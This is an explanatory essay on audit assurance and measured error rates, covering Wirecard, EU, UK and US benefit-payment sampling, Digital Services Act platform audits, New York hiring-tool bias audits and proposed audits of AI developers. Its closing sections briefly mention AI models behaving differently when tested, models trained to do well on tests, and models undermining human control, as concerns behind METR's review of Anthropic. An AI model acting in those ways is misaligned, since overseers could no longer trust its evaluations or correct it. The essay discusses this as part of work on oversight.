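Both studies cover only frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen clients. After Enron they all needed new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them with suspicion. The study counts only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred them.

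If, for example, frauds then came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, and both groups were equally prone to fraud, at most a third of the frauds at the other companies had been exposed. The true share could be lower, because even intense scrutiny might not reveal every fraud at the former clients. The researchers' estimates of this share range from 29% to 52%, depending on how they measure fraud. Their preferred figure is one-third (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), from which they calculate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%).

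The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other auditors' clients. Earlier studies that compared similar companies support this. A harder problem is that the "frauds" are allegations the companies settled out of court, and a company under suspicion may attract more lawsuits whether or not it did anything wrong. One of the study's measures reduces this risk by leaving out dismissed cases and small settlements.

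The 10% also doesn't mean that one company in ten has false accounts. In the researchers' earlier set of lawsuits, 35% concerned a failure to disclose some other lawbreaking, such as price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's. They estimate that 41% of companies misreport in an average year by a much looser measure, based on restatements other than clerical corrections. Their data end in 2005, so these figures don't describe companies today.

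### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined Germany's main share index in 2018. It reported that much of its profit came from partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which processed card payments where Wirecard had no licence. The partners' commissions supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard. By the end of 2019, these accounts were said to hold €1.9bn, about a quarter of the company's total assets.

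EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for about a decade. In 2019 the Financial Times, with help from a whistleblower in Wirecard's legal department in Singapore, published evidence that some of the business was invented. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning short selling of Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists. Wirecard hired KPMG to rebut the allegations, but in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the partner business or the cash.

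In June 2020, while EY was auditing Wirecard's 2019 accounts, the two Philippine banks that supposedly held €1.9bn of the company's cash told EY that the documents supporting the balance were false. EY refused to sign the accounts. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later.

Sampling risk played no part in this failure. The missing cash was supposedly held in a handful of accounts, and the auditor could examine the paperwork for all of them. Testing more of the partners' transactions would not have helped, because someone who can invent a partner's business can also forge its contracts and monthly statements.

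Wirecard's auditor, EY, needed a reliable answer from somebody outside the fraud. The Financial Times reported that for 2016 to 2018 EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money that Wirecard claimed to keep there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and the company. Germany's audit regulator later fined EY for breaches of duty in its audits of those years.

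Wirecard is hard to classify in the fraud statistics. EY could claim to have exposed the fraud, because its refusal to sign the accounts caused the company's collapse. But an employee and the press had exposed it first, and EY had approved the earlier accounts.

### The expectation gap

After Wirecard collapsed, EY said even extensive audit procedures may not uncover a fraud involving collusion. Many investors had assumed an audit would at least establish whether the €1.9bn in reported cash existed. The *expectation gap* is accountants' term for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver.

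Auditors have long replied that the public expects too much of them. In 1896 an English judge called the auditor "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and auditors have quoted the phrase ever since. David Dunckley, then head of Grant Thornton in Britain, told a parliamentary committee in 2019 that auditors were not looking for fraud. On this view, an audit that could detect every forgery would cost far more than investors would pay, and the profession should instead explain more clearly what an audit is.

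Critics answer that the standards already require auditors to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material fraud, so readers who expect auditors to look for fraud have understood the report correctly. Donald Brydon, who reviewed auditing for the British government in 2019, wanted the rules to state plainly that auditors must try to detect material fraud in all reasonable ways. Critics also doubt that explaining audits better would be enough, because inspectors still find firms signing opinions without the evidence the profession's standards require.

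Brenda Porter, a New Zealand accounting researcher, divided the gap into three parts in 1993. In her survey, about half of it came from standards that omit duties the public could reasonably expect, about a third from unreasonable expectations, and the rest from auditors who fall short of their standards. The survey is old and covers one country, but it suggests that neither side's explanation is sufficient.

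The Wirecard case supports the critics more than the profession. Forgery and collusion are a good excuse for an auditor who sought outside evidence and was deceived, but a weaker one for an auditor who did not ask the bank. The profession has a better case on small thefts, which many people expect an audit to find but which an auditor working to a materiality threshold of millions is unlikely to detect.

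### Why nobody knows the true rate

Suppose that 20% of companies give their auditors draft accounts with a material misstatement, and that auditors miss 15% of these. Then 3% of companies will publish materially misstated accounts. The result is the same if 60% of the drafts are wrong and auditors miss only 5%. Auditors would meet the usual 5% target for audit risk in the second case but not in the first, where their miss rate is three times as high. Researchers cannot use restatements to distinguish the two cases, because companies do not normally publish the corrections that auditors persuade them to make before publication.

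Estimates of total fraud don't help either. The members who answered ACFE's survey think that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies* (2025), the median guess for a typical American public company was 2.5%. Both figures are opinions, and for the example company they would mean losses of $40m and $20m respectively.

A regulator could measure the failure rate directly, with the sampling method that auditors use to test controls. It would choose companies at random and have a second team redo each audit from the beginning. If the second teams found no material misstatement in 60 audits, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of audited accounts were materially misstated. To conclude that fewer than 1% were, it would need about 300 audits with the same result.

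Inspectors from the PCAOB and the FRC review parts of the first auditor's work rather than repeating the whole audit. This is much cheaper and gives firms useful advice, but it does not establish whether the accounts were right. Even complete second audits could miss a well-made forgery that had deceived the first team, so the error rate they produced would be a minimum.

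## Sampling audits of government payments and benefit decisions

Governments make millions of payments under detailed rules, and in some places auditors or officials re-examine a random sample of them every year. They publish an estimate of the amount of error that remained in the payments after the usual checks, which nobody does for company accounts. Such estimates exist for the European Union's budget, Britain's welfare benefits and food benefits in the United States.

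### Were the payments lawful?

A company's auditor checks whether the accounts describe the company's transactions correctly, and considers breaches of the law mainly for their effect on those accounts, such as an unrecorded fine. Many public auditors also give an opinion on *regularity*, which is whether officials raised and spent money as the law allows. If a benefits office pays £500 to somebody whose savings are above the legal limit and records it as a £500 benefit payment, its accounts are accurate but the payment is irregular.

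An organisation can therefore pass one test and fail the other. According to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions accounts 2025-26*, the British department's accounts gave a true and fair view, but the auditor qualified the opinion on regularity because of fraud and error in benefits. The EU's results are similar. In October 2026 the European Commission, which manages the EU budget, announced that auditors had given the accounts a "clean bill of health", according to The Brussels Times' *Auditors flag 3.8% spending errors as EU budget delivers science, recovery reforms* (2026). It was the 19th year in a row, but the same auditors had also given EU spending an adverse opinion for the seventh year in a row.

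Brian Gray, a former head of internal audit at the Commission, told The Brussels Times in *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit* that private-sector auditors never give this second assurance on the underlying transactions. If a company overpays a supplier, its profit falls and its owners bear the loss. Public auditors have good reason to give the extra assurance, because taxpayers have no profit figure by which to judge a benefits office, and parliaments expect officials to follow the conditions they attach to public money.

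### How the EU's auditors arrive at 3.8%

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, must give the European Parliament and the member states' governments a *statement of assurance* every year. For 2025, the population it sampled from was €130.8bn of spending. The Court leaves out advances until the recipients have done the work or incurred the costs, because it cannot check before then whether they met the conditions.

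The European Court of Auditors uses monetary unit sampling, and its sample for 2024 contained about 800 transactions. Its *2024 EU audit in brief* defines an error as an amount paid from the budget "for which the payment conditions were not met". The beneficiary, a national authority or the Commission may have made the mistake. A farmer who claims for land that does not qualify and a town that hires a builder without a proper tender both cause errors, even if neither intended to cheat. The Court separately refers suspected fraud to investigators, including 19 cases it reported to the EU's anti-fraud office in 2024.

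Apelblat (2026) reported in *The devil in the details* that the estimated error rate for 2025 was 3.8%, or about €5bn. The Court treats anything above 2% as material. The rate was 6.6% in cohesion funding, which supports jobs and regional development, and 3.9% in agriculture and the environment.

With about 800 items, the auditor in the running example could rule out a misstatement of 0.375% of sales, but only if all the items were correct. The Court finds many errors, so its estimate is much less precise. For 2024 the estimate was 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 4.6%. The whole interval was above 2%, so the Court had good evidence that the error was material.

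The rise from 3.6% to 3.8% is much weaker evidence that spending got worse. If the 2025 estimate is about as precise as the previous one, sampling alone would produce a change at least that large more than three-quarters of the time. The earlier fall from 5.6% in 2023 to 3.6% in 2024 is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a change that large only about once in 80 times. The European Court of Auditors also changed how it quantifies procurement errors, which slightly lowered the 2025 estimate, according to *Gada pārskati* (2026), the Latvian edition of its annual reports.

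The opinion is adverse because the errors are widespread as well as material. In 2024, 69% of the audit population was spending with an estimated error rate of 5.2%, mostly reimbursements of costs under complicated rules. The rest, including salaries and most direct payments to farmers, had a rate below 2%, so reimbursements and similar payments accounted for nearly all of the estimated error.

An adverse opinion carries no automatic penalty. The European Court of Auditors' report starts the *discharge* procedure, in which the European Parliament decides whether to approve the Commission's handling of the budget. The Commission can also make *financial corrections*, which take money back from member states. But the Court found that the Commission took more than a decade to adopt its first such decision on cohesion funds for 2014 to 2020, in September 2025.

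### The Commission's objections

The Commission produces its own estimates, which are usually lower. For cohesion spending in 2024, its figure was below the Court's confidence interval, so chance in the Court's sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. The Commission contrasts the Court's 800 transactions with its own "hundreds of thousands of controls done at EU and national levels".

Doing more checks does not make an estimate more accurate if the checks miss the same errors. Suppose 6% of spending is ineligible and national inspectors overlook half of it. They will report about 3% whether they carry out 1,000 checks or 100,000, though the larger sample will make the wrong estimate look more precise. The Court considers the Commission's estimates to be minimum figures, partly because of weaknesses in the control systems that produce them.

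The Commission has a better argument about timing. The Court's rate covers errors present when it examines payments, but the Commission and member states later correct many of them and recover money. A 3.8% error rate therefore does not mean that the EU permanently loses 3.8% of the budget. However, the Commission has to predict future recoveries to estimate the final loss, as the Court noted in its report on 2018. Correction decisions on cohesion funds take a long time, which is a reason to treat those predictions cautiously.

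The Court and the Commission also disagree about how large an error is. If a town spends €1m of EU money on a sound road but breaks the tendering rules, the error could be the full €1m, because the town did not meet the conditions, or the much smaller amount that a proper tender might have saved. The Court has traditionally counted the whole payment after a serious breach, while the Commission often applies a percentage reduction. A larger sample would not settle this disagreement, because it is not about statistics. European Interest's *Commission pledges more alignment with auditors on EU budget checks* reported that the two were discussing common standards for the calculation.

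Changing the conditions for payment can also change the error rate. Under the EU's pandemic recovery fund, the Commission pays member states for reaching agreed milestones and targets, regardless of their actual costs. Breaches of procurement rules, a major source of error elsewhere, do not affect whether these payments count as correct. The Court therefore gives a separate opinion on the fund, which it qualified for 2025 after finding problems in payments to nine countries. The Commission wants to use a similar model for much of the budget from 2028. Error rates might then fall because there would be fewer conditions to break, even if the EU got no better value for money.

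### Welfare benefits in Britain

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £311.2bn on benefits and State Pensions in 2025-26. DWP measures its own errors by sampling claims, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who leads the National Audit Office (NAO), uses the results to audit the accounts. The six benefits DWP measured that year made up 91% of the spending. For the other benefits, it used older error rates or the rate of a similar benefit.

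The main measure is the percentage of spending that DWP overpays or underpays, according to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system*. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) breaks down the estimates for 2025-26:

| Type | Cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Claimant gives false or incomplete information, with suspected intent | £6.8bn overpaid |
| Claimant error | The same, without suspected intent | £2.0bn overpaid |
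| Official error | Mistake or delay by a public body | £1.1bn overpaid |
| Official error | Mistake or delay by a public body | £1.2bn underpaid |
| Unfulfilled eligibility | Claimant's own mistake leads to too low a payment | £3.7bn less than claimants could have received |

The auditor treats the first four rows as irregular because in each case DWP paid an amount that the law did not allow. Unfulfilled eligibility counts as regular. Claimants whose health gets worse may qualify for more money, but they have no legal right to it until they tell DWP. This treatment is legally consistent, but it means the opinion excludes about three-quarters of the £4.9bn that claimants missed out on. DWP included these shortfalls in its main statistics as claimant error until the method changed in 2023-24.

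DWP and the NAO also disagree about how to classify some errors. When claimants fail to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes counts this as claimant error, even though its own records show what it is paying them. The NAO has objected since 2018-19 that these are official errors. Across the benefits DWP measured in 2025-26, it overpaid £62m by failing to take account of other benefits.

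The auditor has used a materiality threshold of 1%. Irregular State Pension payments were well below it, at £620m out of £145.8bn, or about 0.4%. The Department for Work and Pensions overpaid 6.0% on its other benefits, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, Gareth Davies, qualified his regularity opinion on that spending for the 38th year in a row.

The overall rate can also understate progress on individual benefits. Overpayments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, fell from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending on it, but the overpayment rate for all benefits fell only from 3.3% to 3.2%. Universal Credit still has one of the highest error rates, and spending on it grew from £65.3bn to £79.2bn as new claimants joined and others moved from older benefits.

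### Should the threshold follow what is achievable?

Davies is now considering a higher threshold. Many benefits depend on claimants' changing earnings, savings and health, and Davies thinks that getting error below 1% would require either a different benefit system or much more expensive and intrusive checks. DWP aims to reduce its overpayment rate only to 2.8% by 2028-29, on a measure that includes State Pension, so it could meet its target and still fail a 1% threshold.

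There is a reasonable case for the change. Parliament can learn little about whether DWP is improving from an opinion that has been the same for 38 years. A threshold based on what good controls could achieve at reasonable cost would give managers something to aim for. Gray similarly thinks people should judge the European Commission on how well it limits errors for the money it spends on controls.

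But in a company audit, materiality depends on what matters to readers. The example company's auditor would not raise the threshold to $10m just because the company could not keep its errors below $4m. A clean opinion on British benefits could also lead people to think that billions of pounds of overpayments had disappeared. Publishing the error rate next to the opinion would reduce that risk, and DWP already does so. Davies has not chosen a new figure and plans to decide during the 2026-27 audit, using Universal Credit as a test case.

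### Food benefits in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. The federal government has long paid for the benefits, while states decide who qualifies and how much they get. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households receiving SNAP, totaling roughly 1,000 a year in a large state. State reviewers interview each household, check its income and expenses, and work out what it should have received. Federal reviewers repeat some of these reviews, and the US Department of Agriculture uses any differences to adjust the state's error rate.

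Small errors do not count. The limit for fiscal year 2024 was $56, so a $50 mistake in a month's benefit counted as zero and a $60 mistake counted as $60. The department adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a state that overpays one family by $100 and underpays another by $100 has made $200 of errors, even though its total spending is right. The national error rate for 2024 was 10.93%, made up of 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments. State rates ranged from about 3% in South Dakota to about 25% in Alaska.

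These rates now matter much more to states. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, as Congress passed it in July 2025, makes states pay part of the benefits from fiscal year 2028, depending on their measured error rate:

| Error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

Suppose a state pays out $1bn of benefits a year and its true error rate is 5.5%. If the standard error of its sample estimate is 0.6 percentage points, the state has about a 20% chance of a measured rate of 6% or more, which would cost it $50m. A state with a true rate of 6.5% has the same chance of measuring below 6% and paying nothing. An older federal penalty allows more for sampling risk. It applies only when, for at least two years running, there is a 95% statistical probability that the state's rate is above 105% of the national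 rate.

The law also delays the charge for states with error rates above about 13.3% in 2025 or 2026. A state at 13% could therefore have to pay 15% of its benefit costs in 2028 while a state at 14% paid nothing. Congress gave the worst performers more time to improve, but the delay also gives states just below the cut-off a financial incentive to have a higher error rate.

### When states measure themselves

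State reviewers have manipulated these samples. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that states had used consultants and special committees to reduce reported errors rather than actual ones. The department then found problems with most states' data and published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. From 2017, several states paid to settle Justice Department claims that they had biased their reviews, including Virginia and Wisconsin, which each paid about $7m.

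According to the Justice Department, reviewers gave extra scrutiny to cases that contained errors, looked for reasons to drop them and asked households leading questions. If 100 of 1,000 sampled cases contain errors, finding excuses to drop just 30 of them lowers the share with errors from 10% to about 7%. Federal reviewers may not notice these practices if the state's file contains only the evidence that supports its finding.

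A company's auditor chooses and tests the sample, and must treat an item with no usable evidence as a misstatement. But SNAP reviewers work for the state whose performance they are measuring. At the time of the earlier manipulation, states could win federal bonuses for low error rates. Lowering the measured rate from 10.1% to 9.9% would now save the $1bn state $50m a year, so the temptation to manipulate it is probably stronger. Federal reviewers could reduce this risk by interviewing some households themselves before the state reviews them.

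### People who were wrongly refused

An error rate based on a sample of payments leaves out people whose claims officials wrongly rejected. They received no payment, so the sample cannot include them, just as a sample of recorded invoices cannot include an unrecorded sale.

| System | Overpayments | Underpayments | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU spending | Yes | Not in its definition of error | No |
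| British benefits | Yes | Official error in the main statistics; unfulfilled eligibility separately | No |
| SNAP | Yes | Yes, in the same rate | Yes, in a separate rate |

SNAP reviewers also draw a sample of cases in which the state refused, suspended or ended benefits. The resulting *case and procedural error rate* includes both wrong decisions and procedural failures, such as a notice that did not properly explain the decision. The rate therefore does not show how many people lost benefits they should have had, or how much money they lost.

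The new cost-sharing law does not use this rate. If an official is unsure whether a family qualifies, approving the claim risks adding an overpayment to the payment error rate, which determines the state's bill, while refusing it adds nothing. States may respond by training staff and improving their computer systems, but they can also lower their payment error rate by demanding more paperwork and turning away more families, including eligible ones.

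Appeals are a poor substitute for a sample of refusals. Suppose an office refuses 100,000 claims, 10,000 people appeal and 6,000 win. At least 6% of the refusals were wrong, but the 60% success rate may not apply to the 90,000 people who never appealed. Some of them had weak cases, and others may have been too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal.

Monetary unit sampling cannot measure wrongful refusals, because a refused claim has a recorded value of zero and so cannot be selected. Auditors would need to give each refusal an equal chance of selection. If they re-examined 400 refusals at random and found 40 wrong, they could estimate that about 10% of all refusals were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 13%. For an office that refused 200,000 claims, that would be about 14,000 to 26,000 wrongful refusals. To estimate the money involved, the auditors would also have to work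 out how much each of the 40 claimants should have received.

Even among those who receive benefits, counting people can produce a very different result from counting money. In Britain, unfulfilled eligibility amounts to only 3.3% of spending on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but the National Audit Office reports that around one-tenth of claimants receive less than they are eligible for.

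Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a wrong refusal. If a state rejects an application because the family did not send a payslip, and the state followed the rules, a SNAP reviewer will count the refusal as correct even if the family was poor enough to qualify. Finding out whether the family qualified would mean contacting them and obtaining the payslip, which takes longer than reading the file. This would still miss eligible families who never applied, since no list of decisions includes them.

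## Assurance opinions on algorithmic systems

Auditors of benefit payments check decisions that officials made under written rules. In the European Union, auditors must also give opinions on the largest online platforms, where software chooses what people see and removes much of what breaks the rules. These opinions use the terms of a company audit, including reasonable assurance.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year, these services must assess the risks they create for society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and act to reduce them. They must also explain how they rank content and let users appeal the removal of a post. Under Article 37, each service must hire an independent auditor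 at least once a year to check whether it complied.

Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the growing list of services in August 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million EU users and that all three services must comply by the end of December. Their first audit reports are due within about a year of that deadline.

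### Familiar terms with new meanings

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules for these audits. It requires auditors to assess inherent, control and detection risk for every obligation. It defines reasonable assurance almost exactly as accountants do, but two of its other definitions differ more from accounting usage.

A *misstatement* in a DSA audit is an omission or error in what the platform tells the auditor, or in a test environment it provides. If a platform ignores its users' appeals and tells the auditor so, it has made no misstatement, but the auditor must still find that it broke the law.

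The *materiality threshold* is the point beyond which deviations or misstatements "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions". This definition is nearly circular, because it makes an error material if the error would change the auditor's conclusions. A company auditor's threshold at least depends on what readers of the accounts care about. If a platform fails to explain 1% of its removals to the affected users, the auditor has to decide whether that is a breach. The auditor may express the threshold in words instead of numbers.

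The disclosure rules are stricter than those for American company audits. A platform's auditor must state the materiality threshold, describe the tests and justify the size of every sample. Samples must represent the whole audit period and, where relevant, allow for changes to the software, for personalisation and for groups such as children. If a platform shows teenagers different videos from adults, a sample of adult accounts is not enough. The platform must publish the report within three months of the end of the audit, according to the European Union's summary of the rules, though it may remove confidential information.

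### One failure makes the opinion negative

Auditors assess each obligation separately and reach a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, however minor the obligation.

The first audit report on YouTube, published by Google (2024), lists about 65 provisions for which the company had to declare whether it complied. KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, compared the first two rounds of reports and found that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. If each of 65 provisions had a 6% chance of failing, independently of the others, a platform would avoid a negative opinion about 2% of the time.

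Negative opinions are therefore common. Compact reports that 19 of the 21 services whose second-round audits were published in late 2025 received one. Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

This makes the overall opinion nearly useless for comparing platforms, because one that published incomplete contact details and one that did nothing about serious risks to children would get the same result. A financial auditor, by contrast, could give a qualified opinion if only one item was wrong. DSA auditors have reintroduced something similar in their summary tables. The report on Google Play (Google, 2025) has separate categories for outright non-compliance, partial compliance, and partial compliance that the company has since corrected.

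KPMG's percentages also need careful interpretation because they count every conclusion equally. They add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no conclusion. In the first round, those included some of the most important obligations.

### How auditors tested the software

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examined most of the first-round reports and found the testing very cautious. To check that Facebook acknowledges users' reports of illegal content, its auditor, EY, inspected "a submission" and found that Facebook had sent a confirmation automatically. One case can be enough to test a fixed rule, as with the billing software in the running example, but only if the auditor also knows that the rule works the same way in the app and on the website and that nobody changed it during the year. Holznagel could not tell from the reports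 whether auditors had tried different interfaces, inputs or dummy accounts.

YouTube's *recommender system*, the software that picks videos for each user, is harder to test. EY compared the system's documentation and code with YouTube's public explanation and determined that the main parameters matched. This is useful evidence that the explanation is accurate, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the system promotes disinformation or encourages children to watch for too long.

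In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance about how the company designs, runs and monitors its algorithms. EY's reasons were that algorithms may not work as intended, or precisely enough, and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

Holznagel calls the disclaimer a white flag, since an auditor who suspects that software is faulty or biased has a reason to test it. Company audits support this criticism, because a company's auditor warns readers that an audit may miss fraud but still gives an opinion on the accounts that fraud might affect. EY did say that it had examined the algorithms as far as the specific legal obligations required. That is a fair answer for the duty to publish an accurate description, but a weak one for the duty to assess and reduce risks, because the recommender system is a likely source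 of many of those risks.

Both sides can cite the delegated regulation. According to its preamble, auditors' methods should include tests of algorithms, for example in simulated environments, by attacking the live system, or by reproducing the platform's own accuracy figures. The binding articles require tests of compliance only when the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary. Holznagel responds that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have already published enough to give any auditor reasonable doubts about recommender systems.

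Auditors were similarly cautious about platforms' own risk assessments. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, but apparently did not assess the risks itself. If YouTube had followed a sensible procedure but missed a serious risk, an auditor working this way would probably have missed it too.

More demanding tests are possible. Under an older German law on illegal online content, testers sent platforms large numbers of complaints and recorded the responses. A DSA auditor could do the same and treat each mishandled complaint as a deviation. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ran standard readability tests on the platform's terms of service and stated the benchmark it used.

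### Obligations under investigation

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both sets included the duties to assess and reduce risks and to protect children. The Commission was investigating the platforms, and EY argued that it could not obtain enough evidence for a conclusion because the investigation might produce significant contrary evidence.

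Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a provision on these grounds, and notes that by EY's account Facebook had cooperated fully. The delegated regulation does allow an auditor to withhold a conclusion and explain why reasonable assurance was impossible, but EY could still examine everything Facebook had. If a tax authority opened an inquiry into a company, the company's auditor would not normally stop examining its tax bill, and would probably examine it more closely.

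FTI's audit of X's risk assessments shows that an auditor could reach a conclusion on a matter the Commission was also investigating. FTI reported that it had seen no evidence that X had carried out the assessments in a robust and effective way.

X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round and published BDO's report with an appendix on the nature, timing and results of each test (X, 2025). The change may have been unrelated to FTI's findings, but a platform chooses and pays its auditor and can replace a critical one.

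After a report that is not fully positive, the platform must publicly answer the auditor's recommendations. One answer from X (2025) concerns the duty to deal with out-of-court dispute settlement bodies. BDO gave a conclusion of positive with comments but recommended no measures, because X had procedures ready in case the duty arose.

According to KPMG, Commission investigations still limited what auditors could conclude in the second round. The third round of reports was coming out at the end of 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir have built a public library that lets an AI assistant search them and cite the page.

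### Whose definition of "timely"?

A platform has to handle users' appeals in a "timely" manner, and an auditor cannot test this without deciding what "timely" means. Accountants call the standard for such a test a *criterion*. Accounting rules supply hundreds of pages of criteria for company accounts, but other subjects may have none.

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000* is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, such as greenhouse gas figures and statements about controls. It allows both reasonable and limited assurance. Before accepting the work, the accountant must determine that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are *reliable* if different accountants applying them to the same facts would reach reasonably consistent results. The criteria must also be available to readers.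 Without such criteria, an opinion that a company is "responsible" or an algorithm "fair" might reflect only the auditor's personal preferences.

For Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added the company's own definitions where available. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined timely handling of appeals as within 72 hours. It also had to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and it defined this as seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block.

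Suppose the auditor samples 100 appeals and finds that Facebook answered all of them within 72 hours, but took more than 24 hours to answer 40 of them. Under Facebook's definition, there are no deviations. If timely means within 24 hours, the estimated deviation rate is 40%. Testing another 10,000 appeals would not show which definition is right, just as a larger sample would not settle how much of the payment for a badly tendered EU road counts as an error.

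Holznagel argues that an auditor who accepts the platform's definitions is checking whether the platform followed its own rules. The law also requires platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling. Campaigners complained that this option did not stay on in Facebook and Instagram, but EY, the auditor, did not mention the problem. An auditor who had first worked out what an effective choice required would have been more likely to notice it.

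EY has a reasonable defence. ISAE 3000 lets accountants presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something suggests otherwise, and courts, not accounting firms, ultimately decide what a law means. The delegated regulation also points auditors towards the platforms' benchmarks. Holznagel reads this as covering only how to measure compliance, but the preamble describes an auditor who finds a platform compliant by its own benchmarks, has remarks about those benchmarks, and concludes "positive with comments". The Commission could remove much of the difficulty by defining a few of the vaguer words. Until it does, an auditor who thinks 72 hours is too slow can still say so in the report, which EY did not do in its report on Facebook.

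### Hiring tools in New York

New York City avoided the problem of vague criteria by asking auditors for numbers instead of an opinion. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results.

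For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates the *selection rate* of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and of combinations such as Asian women. Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate gives its *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's impact ratio is:

**15% ÷ 20% = 0.75**

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it may still face a claim under other laws.

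The summary must give the number of applicants in each group, so readers can judge whether chance might explain the difference. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this wide would occur by chance about once in 300 times with 1,000 applicants in each group, but about a third of the time with 100 in each.

Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, but no one can promise that they would agree on whether a platform has reduced its risks to society. The required calculation does not cover age or disability. It also does not show whether the tool selects people who can do the job, since a tool that chose applicants at random would probably have excellent ratios.

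Compliance seems to be poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, and an employer can decide for itself that its software does not "substantially" assist a decision. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Employers with unfavorable ratios also have a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

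The city's enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Levels of assurance for AI developers

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish claims about how safe their systems are, and researchers have begun to propose audits of those claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, suggests four *AI Assurance Levels*, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time at the first level to continuous verification at the fourth, which should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the most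 advanced developers.

Readers could see from the levels how thoroughly the auditor had checked, which they cannot see from a single phrase like "reasonable assurance". The top level is also more ambitious than a company audit, which skilled forgers can defeat. An auditor of an AI developer must also consider that the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

A high level of assurance requires a claim that somebody can check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers AI companies' current claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on the tests, so the criteria are not yet suitable in the sense ISAE 3000 requires. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates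 AI models, thinks outside investigators should for now concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an outside reviewer, examined the AI developer Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

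This conclusion has no equivalent among audit opinions. A company auditor who thought the accounts were probably right but lacked the evidence to be confident would have to issue a qualified opinion or disclaim one, and could not add a best guess. METR's format is more informative because readers learn both what the reviewers believe and how little of that belief rests on the company's evidence. The danger is that a company could quote the agreement and leave out the rest.

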